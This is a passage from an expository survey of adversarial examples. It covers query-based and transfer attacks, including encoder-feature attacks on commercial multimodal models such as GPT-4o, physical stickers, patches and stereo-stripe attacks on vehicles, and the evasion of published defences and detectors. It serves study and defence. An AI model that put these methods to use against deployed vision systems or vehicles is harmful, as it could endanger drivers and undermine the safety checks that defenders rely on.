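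The sum runs over n random directions, and σ sets the strength of the noise. PGD then uses the sign of this estimate. With 25 directions, which require 50 queries, the estimate captures only about 1% of the length of a gradient with 268,203 entries. But the random errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the useful part adds up. Targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05 succeeded for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. At the time, Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its services, so an attack with that many queries would have cost less than $30.

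Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the random search included in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel by the full budget, ε, within each stripe. It then repeatedly chooses a square at random, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour channel, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first square covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, its sides are about 50 pixels long, and once the area has been halved eight times, they are about 3 pixels long.

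Squares suit convolutional networks because the networks' filters respond to small blocks of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, the attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier untargeted L∞ attack. Defences that make the gradients useless affect ZOO and NES as well as white-box attacks, but this attack still works.

### When the target reveals less

Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores only for its top classes, and the number of classes varied. If the attacker's chosen class isn't among them, the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph that the target already assigns to the chosen class. Their attack gradually brings this photograph closer to the image they want misclassified, while NES steps keep the chosen class among the top classes. With a budget of 0.1, they made Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog.

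If the target returns nothing but a label, small changes to an image usually have no visible effect on the answer. Ilyas and colleagues create a score by sending many slightly noisy copies and counting how often the chosen class appears. An image well inside that class's region keeps the label under noise, while one near the border often loses it. On Inception v3, with only the top class visible and a budget of 0.05, each loss of information made the attack more expensive:

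| What the target returns | Success rate, chosen class | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, from the same period, also needs only the label and starts from an image that the target already gets wrong. It alternates random steps along the decision boundary with steps towards the original image, keeping the wrong label throughout. The perturbation shrinks as the attack continues, so a smaller perturbation takes more queries.

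HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, chooses its steps less randomly. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line. It then queries the model with noisy copies of the boundary image. Each label gives only one bit of information, which side of the boundary the copy is on. The attack averages the noise, counting it as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is correct, and the result points roughly at a right angle to the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

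The target's operator can see an attacker's queries, and Papernot and colleagues warned that large numbers of them make an attack easy to detect. A transfer attack sends the target only the final image, but the attacker may not know in advance whether it will work.

### Shared encoders and commercial multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, give transfer a new route. Many of them do not learn to see from scratch. Their developers take an existing image encoder, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and released in 2021, and connect it to a language model. If E is the encoder and h is everything after it, the answer to an image x is h(E(x)). An attacker can then choose another picture z and solve

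minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(z)‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This attack needs only the encoder. If the two sets of features become nearly identical, any system that uses the unmodified encoder receives almost the same information as it would from z. The attacker needn't know the language model, the user's question or even that the system exists. Robot policies built on public encoders have the same weakness.

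Commercial developers rarely disclose their encoders, so attacks on their models usually depend on ordinary transfer between encoders. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used several public encoders as sources. At each step, their method crops a random part of the altered image and moves its features towards those of the target picture. Like random resizing, the cropping is meant to keep the perturbation from depending on one exact view. They reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since followed with newer models.

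That is far above the 18% that Liu's group achieved against Clarifai with a chosen class, but the two figures measure different things. A multimodal model describes a picture in free text, so its description can count as a success if it is close enough to the target picture, and it doesn't have to name one particular class out of a thousand. The high rates also don't prove that OpenAI's models contain a public encoder. Encoders trained separately on similar pictures and captions may respond to the same changes, just as separately trained classifiers do. The attack is more predictable when the target model uses the same encoder as the attacker, but further training of the encoder or a different image resolution can weaken the attack.

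## Universal perturbations, patches and printed objects

The attacks described so far compute a perturbation for one image and write it into the image file. Someone who wants to mislead a car or a robot usually can't edit the camera's files and doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. Such an attacker can only alter something in front of the camera, and the alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In 2016 and 2017 researchers dealt with much of this by optimising the average loss over many images, or over many views of the same object, instead of the loss on one image.

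### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change v that alters a network's label on most images. The group behind DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of all images x

Here ξ is the budget and 1 − δ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v to an image x already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from x + v, adds the result to v, and projects v back inside the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 brightness steps under L∞ and v is (7, −8) for two of the pixels. If DeepFool returns (5, 1) for the next image, the sum is (12, −7), and the projection cuts it to (10, −7). The new v may not change this image's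 label, and it may no longer work on an earlier image, so the algorithm goes through the set repeatedly until it reaches the desired fooling rate.

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images with a budget of 10 steps, then added it to the 50,000 validation images:

| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rate on five other networks |
|---|---|---|
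| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

The fooling rate counts every change of label, including changes to images the network had already misclassified, so it isn't the same as a fall in accuracy. On GoogLeNet, 500 training images were enough to reach a fooling rate above 30%, even though they covered at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Later methods needed no training images, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

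A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times, they got five perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.1. This variety makes them hard to remove by further training. The group trained VGG-F further on images altered with ten precomputed perturbations, but a new perturbation computed for the retrained network still had a fooling rate of 76.2%.

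The classifier gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, which the attack algorithm had not chosen in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

An attacker can make a universal perturbation without seeing the image first, but the perturbation covers every pixel, including the background. The nearest physical equivalent is a change to the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses a sticker with small dots on the lens, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches on the lens. Both attacks require access to the camera, so most physical attacks alter an object instead.

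### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether adversarial examples survive being photographed. They printed clean and altered ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone from roughly straight above, and cropped the photos automatically. They did not adapt the perturbations for printing. The destruction rate below is the share of successful adversarial examples that Inception v3 classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen images.

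| Attack | Budget (steps) | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

Accuracy on photos of clean pictures was between 66% and 80%, so the last attack in the table had almost no effect once its images were printed and photographed. The ranking of the attacks on photographs was the reverse of their ranking on digital files. Kurakin's group attributed this to the iterative attacks' finer perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values. Tests with simulated changes supported this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative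 examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

How much of a perturbation survives also depends on the equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with a newer phone and budgets from 2 to 16 steps. Printing destroyed the plain FGSM and PGD perturbations. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the loss was computed from the classifier's output on the printed and photographed image.

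### The moving-camera objection

Fooling a phone camera held above a sheet of paper is easier than fooling a camera in a moving car. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a road sign from a constantly changing distance and angle, and that a perturbation made for one view will fail in most of the others. A car that misreads a sign in a few video frames but reads it correctly in the rest will usually still respond correctly.

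Researchers photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They tested the prints on YOLO, an object detector, which is a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with the basic iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference, but YOLO was already missing most of the clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attack to prevent.

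One of their results goes against the simple version of the objection. FGSM perturbations computed on a separate sign classifier worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the perturbed signs and 67% of the clean ones, while at 1.5 metres it detected only 7% and 30%. Lu's group put this down to the coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve at a distance. Their more careful claim was that each perturbation works best at one particular distance. They asked whether anyone could make an example that works in most viewing conditions, and wrote that otherwise the subject might turn out to be a curiosity.

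### Averaging over views

An answer came within weeks. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a later paper by Lu's group, recounts that OpenAI published a picture of a cat that a classifier got wrong at many scales, with barely visible changes. A second version also withstood rotation, but its changes were obvious. The method behind such images is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It solves

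maximise E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ] over x′

where y_t is the target class and E is the average over transformations t, drawn at random from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The second term penalises visible change. It measures distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally large to people, and it compares the two images after the transformation, as the camera would see them.

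Each step of the attack samples new views of the picture. One might be turned 10 degrees to the left, slightly enlarged and brighter, another turned 20 degrees to the right and darker, and a third upright at half size. The attack computes the gradient for each view, maps it back to the original pixels and averages the results. The mapping is simple because these changes have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A moves and mixes pixels and b shifts the brightness, so it only requires multiplying the gradient by the transpose of A. If the three gradients for one pixel are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, their average is 0.1 and the attack brightens the pixel. An attack computed only for the second view would have darkened it, which would have weakened the attack in the other two. The same averaging later defeated defences that alter the input at random.

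Athalye's group attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target class. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of 1,000 random views of each picture.

For solid objects, x is the texture, the colour pattern on the surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering still has the form Ax + b. Each step used 40 poses, at least 8 of them new, because each new pose took a lot of computation. On ten digital models with 20 target classes each, the average attack success rate was 83.4%, though it varied considerably between objects.

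To make real objects, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer to the random transformations. They printed two and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints:

| Object | Target class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% (rifle) | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% (espresso) | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. So an adversarial object can work from most viewpoints, but it needs a larger perturbation than a single picture does, and the wider the range of views, the larger the perturbation must be.

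### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to real road signs. They doubted that synthetic transformations capture everything that happens outdoors, so they averaged over real photographs of a sign from various distances and angles as well as over synthetic variations. Their attack solves

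minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y_t) ] over δ

The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background. Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. To place the mask, Eykholt's group first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then ran it again with a mask shaped to look like graffiti, covering the areas where the changes were concentrated.

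The non-printability score (NPS) comes from Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition systems in 2016 with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the products. If a printer can produce three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 because it matches one of them, while a pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The optimiser therefore moves towards printable colours.

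Sharif's group also used a smoothness term, total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a row of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6. Without such a term, an attack tends to produce fine speckle, which a distant camera blurs into an even grey. The stop-sign attack has no smoothness term, but its large black and white stickers are already uniform over most of their area.

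Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers, one on American and one on German signs, and ran white-box attacks on both. The lab test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test they filmed the sign from a car at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The attack success rates below count only the chosen speed-limit sign as a success:

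| Alteration | Classifier | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The more serious limitation is that a person cropped every image to the sign before classification. When Eykholt's group instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign, the targeted success rates of the black and white stickers fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases.

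### From classifiers to detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues focused on the cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign experiments, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They gave several reasons. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the attack was easier than it seemed. The classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so fewer pixels had to change. A detector rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and the box includes some of the surroundings. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, not that detectors were immune.

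The gap closed after about two months, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* in December 2017. Their construction needed large perturbations, but it fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN and also worked as a physical object. Eykholt and colleagues extended their own attack to YOLO at around the same time. The structure of detectors did not protect them, as the objectors had suspected it would, although the objectors were right that the first stickers posed no danger to a detector.

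### The adversarial patch

If a physical attack needs large changes anyway, the attacker may as well drop the limit on their size and restrict only the area. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Patch*. Their patch replaces part of the picture completely and may have any content:

maximise E[ log P(y_t | A(p, x, l, t)) ] over p

The operator A takes the patch p, rotates and scales it as t specifies, and pastes it into image x at location l. Averaging over images as well as locations and transformations combines the aim of a universal perturbation with the method of EOT. The resulting patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. Anyone can print a copy, and attacks on robot arms have since used such patches.

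In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also measured how success depends on patch size, pasting patches of each size at random places in 400 ImageNet pictures. They compared patches trained and tested on one network, trained on five networks together, and trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. All did far better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. But a patch has to produce one chosen class in any scene and at any position, and to do so reliably it must be much larger than the changes in attacks on single images. On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel, or 0.1% of the area, can be enough for an untargeted white-box attack to fool the network on most images.

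The patch was less effective when printed. It had some effect on a commercial phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that one reason was that they had not included a printability term.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) attributes the patch's effect to the classification task. A photograph may show several objects, but a classifier has to give one label, so it learns to pick out the most striking object, and the patch is more striking than any real one. If this is right, a detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana. An attacker who wants to hide an object from a detector therefore has to optimise for that directly, usually with the pattern on the object itself. A patch's limited area also helps defenders, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee against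 patches.

Researchers have since studied physical attacks on more than stop signs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies on vehicle sensors, covers dirt-like road patterns that mislead lane detection and patches that corrupt distance estimates from a single camera. Outside the research literature, Tsui (2026) reports in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that the security researcher Bill Swearingen makes patterns for clothes and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance software.

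### Tests on commercial cars

Nearly all of these experiments attacked networks that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports a test on a single car, in which printed signs made without access to the car's network consistently fooled its sign recognition in real driving.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, made by leading brands in the US. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars using the three published attacks that had transferred between detectors in the physical world, including the stop-sign stickers. They generated the patterns using two public detectors because manufacturers keep their networks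 secret. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign. They did three drives for each combination.

In 28 combinations the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful combinations used the 2017 sticker attack, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%, so success on research models was a poor guide to success on a particular car.

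Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the reason. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If the attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each of those moments gives it a 65% chance overall. When Wang's group recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some hiding attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even in white-box tests.

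However, memory can't explain why attacks failed on all four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack. The one car that was fooled by two attacks did have memory. Poor transfer to unknown networks is probably the larger obstacle. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine, and a car approaching slowly has more chances to detect a sign than one at normal speed.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

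Some physical attacks don't depend on a network's weights. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes one against stereo cameras, which estimate distance using two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance equals the focal length times the gap between the lenses, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a car 20 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, and would put the car at 30 and 15 metres respectively.

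Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind the vehicle underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks.

A gradient-optimised patch exploits what one network has learned and may not work on another. Stripes exploit an ambiguity in the matching problem, which also affects conventional software with no trained weights. Ordinary objects such as fences also have stripes, so the fault is a safety problem even without an attacker. Rampazzi's team therefore changed the software to recognise repetition instead of training it on more examples of bad patterns.

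It is less clear how small such a pattern can be. The university's announcement says that a small, well-placed one can be enough, but gives no sizes or success rates. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plain repetition inside a small patch barely changes its estimated depth, with a patch 7 metres away appearing to be at 7.1 metres. Its attack instead optimises the intervals between the repeated parts. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches over kinds of pattern rather than single pixels, and finds repeated blocks effective when combined with dense holes and sharp edges. By contrast, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimises a texture for the surface of a whole object so that it blends into the background, and reports that a complete driving system then missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

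## Defences that failed and how robustness is now tested

When an attack fails against a defended network, either the network has no adversarial examples within the budget or the attack was too weak to find them. Designers of early defences usually assumed the first. Most of those defences failed against attacks written specifically for them, and current methods for testing robustness grew out of these failures.

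### Defensive distillation

Papernot's group proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A picture of a 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these probabilities, called soft labels, again at temperature 100, but runs it at temperature 1. Researchers hoped soft labels would reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie.

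Carlini and Wagner report that, in the first tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the rate fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

The change of temperature after training explains these figures. Suppose an ordinary network separates two classes by 5 logits, which gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. A network trained at temperature 100 must separate them by 500 to reach the same probability. When the temperature is set back to 1, a gap of 500 pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

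The first attack to break defensive distillation was a simple modification of the saliency-map attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the temperature T before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for distilled networks.

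Their later attack uses the margin between logits as its loss, which bypasses the softmax. It succeeded on 100% of images under L0, L2 and L∞. For a random target class, the average L2 distortion on MNIST was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.60 and 0.33, a large relative increase, but the changes were still invisible. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example the attack could find.

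Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network. They built the examples so that the wrong class led by a margin κ. With κ = 40, practically all of them fooled the distilled network, while κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. They argued that any real defence has to stop transfer, because otherwise an attacker can build the examples on an undefended model. They could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks even with the logits divided by T.

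Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier.

### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

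By 2018, designers routinely tested their defences with iterative white-box attacks such as PGD, and many appeared to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference. The designers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, although the designers of one, a detector, said they had not meant it as a defence.

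Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues call masking that follows directly from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients". They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the threat model that each paper had stated.

| Defence | Dataset | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
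|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
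| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against most of these defences, 0.015 against cascade adversarial training, and L2 budgets against the input transformations and Defense-GAN. The main defence to withstand them was the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group.

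A gradient is shattered when the defence contains a step whose derivative is zero, undefined or misleading. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.61 and 0.64 both become 0.6, so the derivative is zero and backpropagation gives the attacker nothing. Over larger changes, however, the output follows the input closely: raising the pixel from 0.61 to 0.71 raises the rounded value by 0.1. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the real defence on the forward pass but treat the rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass. With g for the preprocessing step and f for the classifier, the approximation is

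gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a step changes the image too much to ignore, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. The gradients are then slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. The attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

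A random defence changes the image or the network in a new way on each run, so a gradient computed on one run may be of little use on the next. Attackers can get around this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several runs. Athalye's earlier group had used the method for printed objects. Stochastic activation pruning, one such defence, randomly switches off some of a network's units. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 0%.

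The random resizing and padding defence enlarges a 299-pixel image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 arrangements. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of arrangements and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more arrangements as computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs to estimate the average gradient across arrangements, which can be done by sampling new ones at each step. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even though it counted as successful on an image only if the classifier got that image wrong in all ten trials.

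Gradients can also vanish or explode. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative network to clean an image before classifying it. The cleaning takes many passes, and backpropagating through all of them is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy and considered a full attack impractical for this reason. Attacking with BPDA, which skips the cleaning step on the backward pass, cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

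Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest digit that its generator G can produce from a list of numbers z. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by searching over z instead of the pixels, a method called reparameterisation. G can already produce every candidate image G(z), so a perfect replacement step would leave it unchanged, and the gradient has to pass through G only once. The search always found an adversarial digit, with about 1.4 times the distortion that an undefended network required.

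However, these digits did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search for the closest digit moved them to a different output of the generator. A second attack using BPDA still left accuracy at 55%, so part of the defence's remaining robustness came from this flaw in its cleaning step.

The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its designers had tried to lower the detector's score by gradient descent and failed, because altering the image changes which neighbours are nearest. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

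### Thermometer encoding, step by step

Thermometer encoding is a defence that seemed to work for the wrong reason. Its designers accepted the linear explanation of adversarial examples, so they tried to make the input nonlinear. They replaced each pixel value x with a list of l entries, where entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten entries, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change in x therefore often has no effect, while a larger one switches an entry between 0 and 1.

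Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on thermometer-encoded inputs, so the encoding's designers wrote their own attack. A CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack at ε = 0.031. When they also trained the network on examples from the attack, its accuracy under attack rose to 80%, far above what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Their own paper reported that adversarial examples transferred from a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. This was a sign that the white-box evaluation was flawed, because a white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack.

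Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and replaced each abrupt step on the backward pass with a ramp:

entry k ≈ min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding each ramp's value up to the next whole number gives back the original encoding. (The paper says to round down, which would turn nearly every entry into 0.) For a pixel of 0.66, the ramps for the first six entries have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0. The pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the first six entries' gradients, which PGD can follow.

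Attacks using these gradients cut the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without any encoding. The network had learned to resist the designers' weak attack but not a stronger one.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence masks its gradients:

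- An attack with one gradient step does better than an iterative attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, and Defense-GAN showed the third. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack used by Defense-GAN's designers fooled its strongest version less than 5% of the time. An attacker with no limit could replace the digit entirely, so the low rate could only mean that the search for adversarial examples had failed.

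The list came with a warning that it might not cover every case, but many designers began to use it as a test to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside a network, at a strength learned during adversarial training, and its designers had reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy was 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

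The same pattern appeared under PGD in all 16 configurations tested, which covered two network designs, two budgets and several ways of adding noise. The comparison is fair because averaging gradients makes no difference for a network without noise, where the gradient is the same each time. The noise also raised clean accuracy by a few points, which suggests that it may have weakened the adversarial training.

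### Adaptive attacks

If no checklist is sufficient, a designer has to try to break the defence with an adaptive attack, one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the attack has to account for the change. Athalye and colleagues add that slowing an attack down, for instance from one second per image to ten, does not make a defence more robust.

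They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack makes the model misclassify the first and second of four images, and another makes it misclassify the second and third. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but the model classifies only the fourth image correctly under both, so robust accuracy is at most 25%.

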